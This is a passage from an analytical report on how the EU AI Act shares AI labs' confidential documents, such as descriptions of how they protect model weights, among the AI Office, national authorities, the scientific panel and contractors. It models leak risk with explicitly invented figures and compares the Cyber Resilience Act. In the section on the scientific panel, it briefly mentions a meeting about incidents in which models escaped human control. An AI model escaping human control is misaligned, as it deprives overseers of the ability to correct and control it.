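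| Article 75(1a) | A serious incident involving a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises | The authority where the provider or its representative is based | The "relevant information" | System | Yes | Not excluded |
| Article 75(2a) | A national authority asks the AI Office to examine a suspected infringement | That country's single point of contact | Whether the Office will act, then major developments and the outcome | System | Yes | Excluded from progress and outcome reports |
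| Article 75a(3) | The AI Office requests information from a company | The authority where the company or its representative is based | A copy of the request, without the answer | System | Yes | Not excluded |
| Article 75a(7) | The AI Office monitors systems with the help of appointed experts | The "relevant competent authorities" | Information obtained through the monitoring | System | Yes | Not excluded |
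| Article 77 | A fundamental-rights body needs documents for its mandate | That body, through the market surveillance authority | Documentation on a high-risk system | System | Yes, if the body needs it | Not excluded |
| Article 88(2) | A national authority asks the Commission to use its powers over a model | Not specified | None promised | Model | No | Not addressed |
| Article 90(2) | The scientific panel issues a formal warning about a model | The Board | Notice of the case and of any measures under Articles 91 to 94 | Model | Yes | Not addressed |
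| Article 92(1) | The AI Office plans to evaluate a model | The Board | A consultation with no set content | Model | Yes | Not addressed |

Most of the rows about models involve sharing very little information. Under Articles 90(2) and 92(1), the Board learns that something is happening. That news could embarrass a lab or affect its share price, but neither article entitles the Board's members to see the evidence. General news about enforcement is shared even more widely. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the AI Office briefed the advisory forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, on its enforcement work.

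Articles 53(1)(a) and 55(1)(c) can give national authorities more information. An incident report may describe a working attack, and the words "as appropriate" in Article 55(1)(c) leave it unclear when a lab should send one to a national authority as well as to the Commission. Uuk also reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A national authority would have a good argument for receiving the report if such an incident harmed people in its country. But it is hard to see which of the 27 member states would have a special claim to a report about an incident during internal testing in California.

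Article 53(1)(a) seems to let a national authority ask a lab directly for its model's technical documentation. Article 53(3) also requires labs to cooperate with national authorities "as necessary". But only the Commission can enforce these duties, so if a lab refuses, the authority still has to go to the Commission.

The Code of Practice removes much of the doubt for labs that have signed its transparency chapter. The chapter's Model Documentation Form marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. A lab provides the items meant for authorities only when the AI Office requests them, either for its own work or on behalf of a national authority. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. Under the form, national authorities therefore make their requests through the AI Office. The form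 does not bind companies that have not signed the chapter, such as Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok.

The form covers matters such as a model's architecture, training data and energy use. It has no questions about how the lab protects its weights, so a national authority would not learn this even from a complete form.

A copy of a lab's technical documentation may be in a member state before any official asks for it. Article 54 requires labs from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union, who must keep a copy available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model goes on sale. The representative may be a subsidiary of the lab or an outside firm. The copy does not have to include security measures, since Annex XI does not cover them.

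### How the Omnibus shares information back

The Digital Omnibus moved supervision of many AI systems to the AI Office and required it to keep national authorities informed. The AI Office must forward incident information to them, send them copies of its requests, tell them about inspections in advance, and warn the authority concerned before restricting a system on that country's market.

Article 75a(7) goes furthest. It lets the AI Office appoint outside experts, auditors and staff from national authorities to help it monitor the systems under its exclusive competence. Information obtained through this monitoring "shall be shared with the relevant competent authorities of the Member States". Those authorities do not have to ask for it, and the AI Office has no express power to withhold parts it considers too sensitive.

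How much this covers depends on two unclear phrases. "Such monitoring actions" could mean only work involving appointed experts, or all monitoring of those systems. The "relevant" authorities could be those that lent the experts, those where the provider is based, or those of every country where people use the system. A popular chatbot is available in all 27 EU countries, so on the broadest reading one investigation could produce at least 27 national copies of the information.

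There is a decent argument for reading the duty broadly. Article 75(2a), which the same lawmakers added, requires the AI Office to report on its proceedings "without disclosing any confidential information". Article 75a(7) has no such words, which suggests that lawmakers meant confidential material to be shared. But Article 78 requires everyone involved to protect business secrets and public security, and it is hard to call an authority relevant if it has no task to perform with a document. The AI Office could reasonably send full findings to the authorities that need them and a short summary to the others.

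The duty to share does not cover information that the AI Office collects about models under Articles 91 and 92, including a lab's answers to the August 2026 requests, however sensitive they are. But a frontier lab often provides both a model and a system built on it, and one security measure may protect both. The AI Office has no general duty to share a description of that measure if it requests it under Article 91, but the duty may apply if it requests the same description while monitoring the lab's chatbot under Article 75a. The AI Office should therefore request security information under Article 91 where it can. That would also be the natural legal basis, because the duty to protect a model with systemic risk comes from Article 55.

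The Omnibus also changed how information moves within a country. Article 77 now requires market surveillance authorities and fundamental-rights bodies to exchange information where this is necessary for effective supervision, a duty that the Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* marks as new. This gives companies some protection, since they now deal with one authority instead of several separate requests. But the authority already has a copy of the information when the equality body or ombudsman receives one.

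A market surveillance authority has other duties to share information. It must report annually to competition authorities on anything that may interest them, and should inform the European Central Bank of findings relevant to large banks. When it restricts a dangerous system, it must notify the Commission and the other member states, giving "all available details". None of these duties is aimed at a lab's security measures, and an authority should be able to meet them without mentioning any. But they make it harder for the AI Office to predict where a document will end up after the Office shares it.

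### The shared database

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says that national authorities will use "existing EU tools" to exchange information, but does not name them. The main candidate is the Information and Communication System on Market Surveillance (ICSMS), which the Commission maintains for authorities that check products such as toys, machines and electrical goods. Regulation 2019/1020 requires these authorities to record their test reports and the action they took after an in-depth check, and the AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems.

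Article 34 of the regulation gives access to the system to the Commission, market surveillance authorities, national liaison offices and the authorities that control products at the border, which are mostly customs services. These are far more bodies than countries have designated under the AI Act. CMS's figure of around 2,000 may be a fair indication of how many bodies could have accounts, but it is a poor count of AI regulators. Account holders cannot necessarily open every file, so the permissions on each file matter more than the number of accounts.

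ICSMS also has a public part that shows consumers which products authorities have found to be dangerous. Authorities use a separate system, Safety Gate, for urgent warnings. Both were designed mainly to spread news of unsafe products quickly, whereas a lab's description of its security needs to be kept confidential.

Article 75(3) applies the mutual-assistance rules in Chapter VI of Regulation 2019/1020, with the necessary adaptations, to national authorities' requests for information about models, which the AI Office supervises. Under those rules, authorities must send their requests and all related communication through ICSMS, using standard forms. On a literal reading, the AI Office's answer about a frontier model could therefore pass through a database built for product inspectors.

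The words "with the necessary adaptations" should allow a safer method. The AI Office could record in ICSMS that it has answered a request and send the sensitive part to a named official through an encrypted channel. It could also let that official read the document in Brussels. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes the national contact point as the central link to the AI Office. A contact point can check who is asking, but it does not need a copy of every answer it helps to arrange.

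### When the Commission must hear the company first

Article 75(3) does not require the AI Office to consult a lab before passing the lab's information to a national authority, but two older competition cases suggest that the Office may sometimes have to.

In *AKZO Chemie v Commission*, case 53/85, a small British company complained that the Dutch chemicals group AKZO was trying to drive it out of a market. The Commission gave the complainant documents that AKZO considered confidential. In 1986 the Court of Justice held that a complainant may in no circumstances receive documents containing business secrets. If the Commission disagrees with a company about whether a document contains such secrets, it must hear the company, adopt a reasoned decision, and give the company a chance to go to court before it hands over the document. The Commission had sent the documents before giving AKZO that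 chance, so the Court annulled its decision.

*SEP v Commission*, the Dutch gas case from 1994, extended this protection to transfers between authorities. SEP, an electricity company, had agreed to buy gas from the Norwegian company Statoil, and the Commission wanted to see the contract. Under the competition rules of the time, the Commission had to send copies of the most important documents to national authorities. SEP objected that Dutch officials would learn its terms with Statoil, and that the Dutch state was a major shareholder in Gasunie, SEP's usual gas supplier.

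The Court agreed that professional secrecy was not enough protection in that situation. Officials who had read the contract could keep it secret and still let it influence the commercial policy of a company the state partly owned. SEP still had to give the contract to the Commission, but the Court held that when a company expressly objects to a transfer on such grounds, the Commission must follow the *AKZO* steps before sending the document to the national authority.

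The Court's reasoning should apply to the AI Act, at least in part, because the Court relied on a general principle that companies are entitled to protection of their business secrets, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. A comparable conflict of interest could arise in France, which planned in June 2026 to make its consumer and competition directorate, part of the economy ministry, the coordinating market surveillance authority. France's public investment bank has invested in Mistral AI. An American lab could argue that its training methods should not go to a ministry with an interest in a competitor's success.

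The AI Office could answer that the Act requires national authorities to be independent and impartial, and that Article 75a(8) or Article 78 limits what they may do with the material. These are fair points, but the officials in *SEP* were also bound by secrecy. The better objection is that most transfers involve no such conflict. The Cypriot communications commissioner does not compete with OpenAI, and *SEP* does not give a company a general right to veto exchanges between authorities.

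Time could also be a problem. The AI Office has 30 days to answer a request under Article 75(3), and within that period it would have to hear the lab, write a decision and leave time for an urgent application to a court. The implementing regulation lets labs object to a disclosure only once the Commission has opened proceedings that may lead to a fine, and it is uncertain whether "disclosure" there includes a transfer to another authority. In an ordinary exchange, a lab would have to rely on the case law to object.

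That case law protects only companies that raise their concerns. A lab that knows an authority has a conflict of interest should therefore name that authority and the sensitive passages when it first answers the AI Office, because it may never learn that another country has asked for the document.

*AKZO* and *SEP* don't closely fit a lab's security description, because they concern harm to a company from a competitor or an official with a conflict of interest, while the main danger from a leaked security description is theft by an outsider. A lab could still invoke the *AKZO* procedure because the description is probably a trade secret. But if it relied on *SEP* to challenge a national authority's weak computer security, it would be asking a court to extend that case beyond conflicts of interest. A better argument would be that the authority has not met its duty under Article 78(2) to put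 adequate security in place.

### Following one document

Suppose an American lab received one of the August 2026 requests and sent the AI Office a ten-page description of how it protects its model weights, covering where they are stored, who can access them and how the lab would detect a theft.

In an ordinary year, the lab and the Commission hold the ten-page document. If the lab's outside lawyers prepared the answer and its authorised representative submitted it, four organisations hold it, though several people within each can probably open the file. No national authority receives a copy. The Board might learn that the AI Office plans to evaluate the model, but it has no right to the document.

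Suppose that in 2028 the authorities in Cyprus, Germany and Ireland jointly investigate a recruitment tool that another company has built on the lab's model. They suspect that an intruder altered the model so that the tool rejects certain applicants. The company that built the tool cannot tell them how the lab controls access to the weights, so each authority sends the AI Office a request under Article 75(3).

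The number of holders depends mainly on how the AI Office answers. The table starts from the four holders in the ordinary year in which the lab used outside lawyers and a separate representative.

| What happens | Organisations holding all or part of the description |
| --- | --- |
| The AI Office sends only its own conclusion | 4 |
| It sends the relevant passages to the three authorities | 7 |
| Each authority then passes them to one fundamental-rights body | 10 |
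| One authority in every member state receives them | 31 |

The second row is the most realistic case of the document spreading. Even then, the three authorities would probably receive only one or two pages about access controls, since the AI Office does not have to send them the rest. The third row is less likely, because an equality body needs to know whether the tool discriminates and has little use for a lab's access controls.

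The outcome in the last row would require every country to make a request under Article 75(3), which is very unlikely. It is more plausible if the investigation concerns the lab's own chatbot and the AI Office obtains the description while monitoring the chatbot with appointed experts. Article 75a(7) could then require the Office to share the description without any request. A country like Ireland might also have more than one relevant authority. No public case has yet tested how widely the AI Office will apply the duty to share.

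## Access by the scientific panel and other outside experts

The AI Office cannot judge every model with its own staff, so outside experts may see some of the information that labs send it. The best known of these experts are the 60 members of the scientific panel, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most are academics. The rest work in independent research, in civil society or for organisations linked to the public sector, according to the European Commission's page about the panel.

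### The panel's tasks and duties

The panel's main task under Article 68(3) is to support enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Members can warn the AI Office about systemic risks, advise it on classifying models, and help develop tests and templates. They also support national authorities on request, including in cross-border investigations, and advise the AI Office when the Commission reviews a disputed national measure. Much of this work doesn't require confidential information. An expert can design a test for dangerous biological knowledge without reading any lab's risk assessment, but would find it hard to tell whether a lab's own test was sound without seeing how the lab ran it.

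Article 68(4), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires members of the scientific panel to be impartial, keep the information they obtain confidential, and neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. Each member must also draw up a public declaration of interests.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the panel. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) ruled out any contract with a provider. Read literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot, so the regulation's wording is more sensible.

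The application form asked about jobs, advisory work and research funding over the previous five years, and about investments of more than €10,000. A declared interest did not automatically disqualify a candidate, but the Commission could exclude a member from particular work because of it.

### Who sees a lab's answer

Article 91(3) lets the Commission request information from a lab when the scientific panel needs it for its tasks. The provision mistakenly cites Article 68(2) for those tasks. That paragraph sets the conditions for panel membership and refers to the tasks "set out in paragraph 3". A lab could contest a request because of this error, but it would probably fail, because the literal reading would make Article 91(3) pointless and Regulation 2025/454 cites the correct paragraph.

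A rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a particular task, must make the request, and at least a third of the panel must authorise it, which means 20 members on a panel of 60. The rapporteur must show that she cannot do the task without the information and that she is asking for no more than she needs. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. The Office regularly reports these requests and its decisions to the Board, so national governments can learn what information the panel requested but not what the lab answered.

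Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read the answer, and only for a limited time. The AI Office must give them access through "secure means". Before it does, the rapporteur must declare that she will use the information only for the stated purpose and describe how she will keep it confidential. The Office can refuse access if it foresees a security problem. Under the regulation's preamble, all the requesting members should make this declaration, but Article 17 requires it only from the rapporteur. Since the contributors can read the same answer, the AI Office should ask them for the declaration too.

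A request of this kind therefore adds three readers rather than 60. But Article 17 covers only answers the panel itself asked for. The AI Office also holds reports from signatories of the Code of Practice and answers to its own requests, including those of August 2026. If it shows panel members one of these documents to get their advice, they must still keep it confidential, but the limits on the number of readers and the length of access do not expressly apply.

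According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on subjects that included incidents in which models had escaped human control. Members may have worked from what the labs had already disclosed publicly. But if the AI Office shared unpublished incident reports with the whole panel, up to 60 people could have learned their contents. The Office would do well to apply the limits in Article 17 to everything confidential that it shows the panel.

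### Qualified alerts

The panel can also act without a request from the AI Office. Article 90 lets it issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the alert must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. An alert can lead to requests for information, an evaluation or a formal designation of the model as posing systemic risk.

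At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for an alert, but because access is limited, the best evidence may be in an answer that only three members have read. The regulation does not specify whether the others should then vote on a summary without the confidential parts or the AI Office should let more of them read the original.

The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface, and the AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. It must inform the Board before it takes any measure, but not if it closes the alert. Nobody has to tell the lab, which may learn of the alert only when a request arrives. If the AI Office acts, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures, and they may need to see more of the lab's documents to do so.

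### Experts who help national authorities

Under Article 69, member states can call on panel members to support their own enforcement, and may have to pay for the help. A market surveillance authority sends its request to the AI Office, which checks within two weeks that the request is necessary and proportionate and that the panel has the capacity. The Commission then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

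In these cases the documents may come from the national authority. Article 17 does not require the authority to use the Commission's secure channel, so the documents' security depends on what the authority arranges with three experts, who may each live in a different country outside its own. The panel's general duty of confidentiality applies, and most of the files should concern AI systems rather than a frontier lab's model.

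Authorities may eventually also get help from "Union AI testing support structures", which test AI systems and give technical advice. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one. In 2024 the Commission invited bids for a pilot, which was to produce testing procedures, training material for authorities and recommendations for a permanent facility. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any structure yet. A testing facility could be a safer place for sensitive files than individual experts' laptops, because it can have locked rooms and its own security staff, but Article 84 does not require either.

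### Evaluators and contractors

Experts who evaluate a model under Article 92(2) may see much more than panel members who read documents, since they can receive the same access as the lab's own employees. The European Commission can appoint panel members directly, choose people from a standing list, or hire evaluators through public procurement. It must consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and what contracts the candidate has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically excludes a candidate, which is probably wise because some of the people who know most about testing frontier models learned it by working with the labs.

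A lab can object to an evaluator who lacks the expertise, independence or diligence that Article 68(2) requires. The Article does not list computer security, although a lab could argue that an evaluator who is careless about it is not diligent. The Commission can dismiss an evaluator who fails to maintain adequate safeguards, but it may not discover the failure until information has leaked.

The AI Office has also hired contractors. Its tender for technical assistance on AI safety was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The sixth covers software and cloud infrastructure for testing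 AI agents.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the CBRN consortium, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) describes a second consortium, which will work on sociotechnical risks until the end of 2028. It includes the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. It is unclear who leads the other four lots.

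Most of this work does not require a lab's secrets. The contractors model risks, brief the AI Office on new developments and build tests that the Commission keeps private, so they are more likely to hold the AI Office's secrets than a lab's. But the tender also covers red-teaming (adversarial testing) and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The results could be as sensitive as anything in a lab's own risk assessment, and in the CBRN consortium, six organisations might handle them.

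The tender notice contains no security requirements, which would normally be in the tender specifications or the contracts. Article 78 covers the contractors in any case, and the security rules for evaluators apply to any contractor the Commission appoints under Article 92(2).

### Securing an individual

The Commission can install the same software on all its officials' computers and control which networks they use, but it has no such control over the equipment of a professor on the panel. Her university runs her email, and she may write her notes on her own laptop, which she probably takes to conferences. The table compares these weak points with what Regulation 2025/454 and the 2025 call require from panel members.

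| Weak point | How information could leak | What the rules require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University account | An intruder in the university's network reads her email or files | No rule on accounts |
| Personal laptop or phone | A thief takes the device, or malware copies what is on it | No rule on devices |
| Travel | Somebody searches or copies the device at a border or in a hotel | Reimbursement of travel costs, but no rule on what she may carry |
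| Other employers | She uses what she learned in other work | Independence from AI providers and a public declaration of interests |
| End of the term | Her notes and copies stay on her devices | Continued secrecy, but no check on what she has kept |

Panel members still have confidentiality duties despite the missing rules. Each has signed a declaration of confidentiality, and the regulation requires them to follow the Commission's rules for classified and sensitive non-classified information. A rapporteur who asks for a lab's answer must also describe how she will protect it, so the AI Office can reject inadequate safeguards, such as storing the file in a university inbox. The panel's rules of procedure could give more detailed instructions. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish these rules, but the European Commission's page on the panel did not mention them as of its last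 update on 5 November 2026.

Members do not need a security clearance to join the panel. According to the privacy statement attached to the call, the AI Office checked applicants' publications and other public information, particularly for conflicts of interest. Under the Commission's rules, a member needs a clearance to read anything classified "EU Confidential" or higher, but a lab's documents are normally unclassified.

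Panel members' other employers can be a problem even when they are not AI companies. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, is on the panel, and FAR.AI works for the AI Office under contract. The independence rules allow this because they concern ties to AI providers, and the overlap may well be useful. But someone who receives a document in one role may find it hard to ignore in the other. The regulation also sets no waiting period after a member leaves. A member could read about one lab's training methods and join its rival the month after her term ends, and only her duty of secrecy would stop her from using what she knows.

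The Commission publishes panel members' names, CVs and declarations of interest. This lets the public check their independence, but it also gives attackers a list of people to target with convincing fake emails. The regulation does not require the AI Office to announce which three members are working on a particular lab's documents, so the office could reduce the risk by withholding that information.

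### The expertise the AI Office would lose

Barring outsiders from reading the labs' documents would keep the documents safer but make supervision worse. The call sought experts in eight areas, from biological weapons and cyberattacks to measuring computing power, which is a lot for the AI Office's small evaluation unit to cover. An official without a background in virology may not notice that a lab tested its model on questions that were too easy. SecureBio brings an existing virology test to the CBRN consortium and will compare models' performance with that of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). It had already won a contract for similar work from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Office would need years to build the same experience.

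Requiring clearance from every panel member would be a poor solution. Eleven of the 60 members, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, are listed under countries outside the EU and the European Economic Area. European authorities could find it hard to check their backgrounds. Many members will also spend their whole term on methods and templates that contain no secrets.

Most of the weak points have cheaper remedies. The AI Office could let panel members read documents through a remote connection to the Commission's servers, with downloading and printing switched off, or lend them laptops that it controls. Neither measure would stop a member from photographing a page, but both would keep the file off a university's network.

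Descriptions of how labs protect their weights need more careful handling. Few people have to read them, and the panel was recruited partly for expertise in providers' cybersecurity, so the AI Office could ask two or three specialists to read them in Brussels. It could choose people who already have a security clearance, because Regulation 2025/454 lets the Commission consider "security concerns" when it assigns a task.

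## Does each additional holder widen the attack surface?

Each additional holder gives an attacker another place to steal a document from, so in a narrow sense it always widens the attack surface. But the claim that distributed enforcement exposes a lab's secrets to more attack can mean three different things:

- **There are more points of entry.** This is true as soon as one more body has a copy or can open the file, however well that body protects it.
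- **A given document is more likely to leak from somewhere.** This is true if the new holder might lose the document in a year when the lab keeps its own copy safe. The size of the increase depends on how many holders there are, how careful they are and how long they keep the document.
- **The authorities are an easier route than the lab to what attackers most want.** This is true only if the authorities hold that material, or something that leads to it, and are easier to break into than the lab.

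Suppose the AI Office holds only a lab's risk assessment. The assessment is now more likely to leak because attackers can reach it in more places, but a thief who wants the model's weights is hardly any closer to them. If one authority instead kept a copy of the weights on a badly protected server, the lab's most valuable secret would be easier to steal from that authority than from the lab, even with only one additional holder. The number of authorities therefore doesn't show whether they are easier to steal from than the lab.

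### The argument and its premises

The full argument against distributed enforcement has four premises:

1. The authorities hold material that is worth stealing.
2. That material reaches many of them.
3. Some of them have weaker security than the lab.
4. Their failures add to the lab's own risk.

The claim that authorities hold valuable material is right about a small number of documents but weak for the rest. Authorities seldom hold model weights, but current security plans and some risk assessments would be dangerous if leaked, even without the weights. The AI Office probably already holds some material of this kind after its requests of August 2026.

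It is much less clear that this material reaches many authorities, since the AI Office normally decides what to pass on about a model. For information about models, this is the weakest of the four premises. The law sets no maximum number of recipients, and the duty to share monitoring results under Article 75a(7) could be read broadly. That is a good reason to watch how the Office applies the duty, but it doesn't show that wide sharing happens now.

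Some authorities may be less secure than the lab, although labs don't set an especially high standard, because they have thousands of employees and contractors and are under pressure to release products quickly. The available figures on governments are only indirect. The EU agency ENISA gave the member states an average of 71.53 out of 100 in its 2026 index, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Twenty-two countries scored between 60 and 80, two scored higher, and three scored between 40 and 60. The index measures national policy and practice, so a high score does not show that a country's AI authority is secure. In a separate ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to apply critical security updates to critical systems. An authority that outsources its document storage may depend on such a company.

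The critic needs only one recipient to be less secure than the lab, which is very probable if there are 27 of them. If the AI Office is the only recipient, the critic has to show that the AI Office itself is weak. The reply therefore works only if the material actually reaches many authorities.

Adding up each holder's risk of a breach can overstate the total risk for two reasons. First, the same flaw may expose several holders. If a lab and an authority use the same faulty software, an attacker may breach both in the same week, and the authority's copy then makes little difference. Second, supervision may improve the lab's own security. For example, the AI Office might read a security plan, find an old account that still has access to the model weights, and make the lab close it. A critic could fairly reply that this benefit comes from the first competent reader. The tenth authority to receive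 the plan adds about as much risk as the second but is unlikely to find much that the others missed.

### How likely a leak is

A simple formula combines these risks. Let p be the chance that the lab loses a document in a given year, and q the chance that any one authority loses it. If n authorities have the document and their failures are independent, the chance that it leaks from at least one holder is:

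1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The part after the minus sign is the chance that the lab and all the authorities keep the document safe. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them does not.

Nobody knows the true values of p and q, so the figures below are invented. They are based on a 5% chance that the lab loses the document in a year and a 2% chance for each authority, which makes every authority safer than the lab.

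| Who holds the document | Calculation | Chance of a leak in one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab alone | p | 5% |
| The lab and the AI Office | 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 | 6.9% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that two national bodies also receive it | 0.9 × 6.9% + 0.1 × 10.6% | about 7.3% |
| The lab and 27 authorities, if half of each authority's risk is a failure common to all | 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99^27 | about 28% |
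| The lab and 27 authorities that fail independently | 1 − 0.95 × 0.98^27 | 44.9% |

On these figures, a document held by 27 authorities is about nine times as likely to leak as one held by the lab alone, even though each authority is more careful than the lab. The worry about distributed enforcement therefore applies even if regulators are competent, but it depends on all of them receiving the document. The AI Act's usual arrangement for information about models is much closer to the second and third rows of the table, where the chance of a leak rises by about two percentage points.

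Supervision could cancel that increase. If the AI Office's questions led the lab to reduce its own risk from 5% to 3%, the combined risk would be 4.9%, slightly less than the 5% the lab faced alone. Nobody has measured whether supervision has this effect, but the effect wouldn't have to be large to outweigh the risk added by one careful holder.

The risk also grows with time. An authority with a 2% chance of losing a document each year has a 9.6% chance of losing it within five years and an 18.3% chance within ten. Ten years is about as long as the AI Office might justify keeping evidence in an enforcement file. A leak in the tenth year will often do less harm, because many of the lab's secrets will be out of date by then.

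The most useful safeguard depends on how many authorities have the document. The next table applies several safeguards to the same invented figures.

| Safeguard | Leak risk with 27 authorities | Leak risk with the AI Office alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.9% | 6.9% |
| The lab halves its own risk | 43.5% | about 4.5% |
| Each authority halves its risk | 27.6% | about 6% |
| Each authority deletes the document after three months | 17.1% | 5.5% |
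| Only three authorities receive it | 10.6% | Not applicable |

If a document would otherwise go to 27 authorities, sending it to fewer of them reduces the risk more than any other safeguard in the table. It is also cheap, whereas halving the risk at 27 authorities would require new equipment and staff in every country. Early deletion is the next best option and costs little. If only the AI Office receives the document, most of the remaining risk is at the lab, so improving the lab's security helps most.

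### Weakest links

The theory behind this argument comes from the economics of public goods, which are things that benefit everyone in a group. On a low island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall in front of his own land, the lowest stretch decides when the island floods. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied the idea to the reliability of systems. He distinguished three cases:

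- **Total effort.** Reliability depends on the sum of what everybody does.
- **Weakest link.** It depends on whoever does least.
- **Best shot.** It depends on whoever does most.

Keeping a copied document secret is close to the weakest-link case, because one careless holder can leak it however careful the others are. Varian's main concern was free riding, where people do too little because they rely on others. In theory the problem should be milder here, because nobody can rely on other holders' care to make up for their own carelessness. But this assumes that a careless holder suffers from the leak. When an authority leaks a lab's document, most of the damage falls on the lab or the public, so the authority has less reason to spend money on preventing it.

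A group of holders is also less secure than its weakest member. Technocrazed, which reproduces an engineering textbook, describes a design team that expected a system to be exactly as reliable as its worst component. The system was less reliable than that, because the better components sometimes failed too. Suppose a lab with a 5% risk of leaking a document shares it with three authorities, two with a risk of 1% and one with a risk of 10%. The chance of a leak is then 16.2%. Keeping the document from the weakest authority reduces that chance to 6.9%, while keeping it from one of the stronger ones only reduces it to 15.4%. The AI Office would therefore gain a lot from knowing which recipient is the weakest, but the AI Act gives it no systematic way to find out.

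One flaw in the sea-wall comparison is that water getting through any gap floods the whole island, whereas a thief gets only what the authority he robs has on file. The theft of two pages about access controls from an equality body is much less serious than the theft of a complete security plan, yet the formula counts each as one leak.

The difference is greatest for the weights. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab has a 1% chance of losing its weights in a year, and that this chance doubles if its security description leaks. A 2% chance of a leak from the AI Office would raise that risk from 1% to 1.02%. If 27 authorities held the description, with a 42% chance that at least one leaked it, the risk would rise to 1.42%. Even a high chance of losing the document can therefore add only a small chance of losing the model. The doubling is a guess, though, and a description that revealed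 an unguarded way in could do much more harm.

Attackers also choose their targets, but the formula treats break-ins as chance events. Grossklags (2008) applied Varian's three cases to computer security and added a fourth, the weakest target, in which the attacker goes after the least protected participants. If an attacker knows that a poorly defended authority has the same file as a well-defended lab, he will attack the authority, and its risk will be higher than its past record suggests. But he may not know who has the file, or he may prefer the place with the most to steal. The AI Office could attract more attacks than any national authority because it receives answers from many labs.

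If 27 authorities use the same database, one flaw can expose them all. A leak is then less likely than if they failed separately, as the 28% figure shows, but each leak is likely to be larger. Sharing can also help if the authorities read the document on a single AI Office server and keep no copies, because the Office could then close any account an attacker had taken over.

### The dispute over reporting software flaws

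EU lawmakers have had a very similar argument about the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, such as phones, routers and business software. The Act requires manufacturers to tell public authorities about flaws that attackers are already exploiting, often before a fix exists, and a list of such flaws would be very useful to a hacker.

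The original proposal required companies to report these flaws to ENISA within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"*. Senior figures from more than 50 organisations objected in an October 2023 open letter (R Street, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements*, 2023). They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a real-time database of unrepaired flaws, which would be "a tempting target for malicious actors". They also warned that governments might use the flaws for spying, and that researchers might stop reporting flaws to manufacturers if every report led to many official notices. The US government's Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board (ISPAB) also feared that early disclosure to ENISA and the member states would increase cybersecurity risk.

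The experts said that even if the reports contained few technical details, a skilful person could reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists. They asked lawmakers either to delete the duty or to delay it until after a fix was public, and to ban the use of reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attack.

Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline. But under the final text on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer reports through a single platform to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. ENISA normally sees the report at the same time. The CSIRT then forwards it to its counterparts in the countries where the product is available, possibly all 27, and gives market surveillance authorities the information they need.

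Several provisions limit what these recipients learn, and when:

- The second report, due within 72 hours, covers only the general nature of the flaw and how attackers use it. The detailed description can wait until 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.
- The CSIRT can delay forwarding a report on justified security grounds.
- In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only general information.
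- While a flaw has no remedy, the authorities must share information about it under strict security protocols and only with those who need to know.

The final law partly met the experts' requests. It requires reports only of flaws exploited by a malicious actor, so a researcher who tests one in good faith does not trigger a report. But the reporting provisions do not expressly ban using the flaws for espionage.

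The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) added a rule that the AI Act lacks. A CSIRT may withhold a report from another country's CSIRT if a cyberattack has cast doubt on that team's ability to keep it confidential, or if there is sufficient reason to believe that the team's capabilities are inadequate, for example because of outdated software or a serious lack of resources. In the second case, the team must provide evidence that it has fixed the problem before it receives the report. A CSIRT can also stop sending reports through the platform if an incident there puts their confidentiality in doubt.

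This is a sensible answer to the weakest-link problem because it excludes one unsafe recipient without stopping cooperation with the others. The AI Office would benefit from a similar power over national authorities. It would have to use that power carefully, because a country could reasonably suspect the Office of using security as an excuse to keep control of a case.

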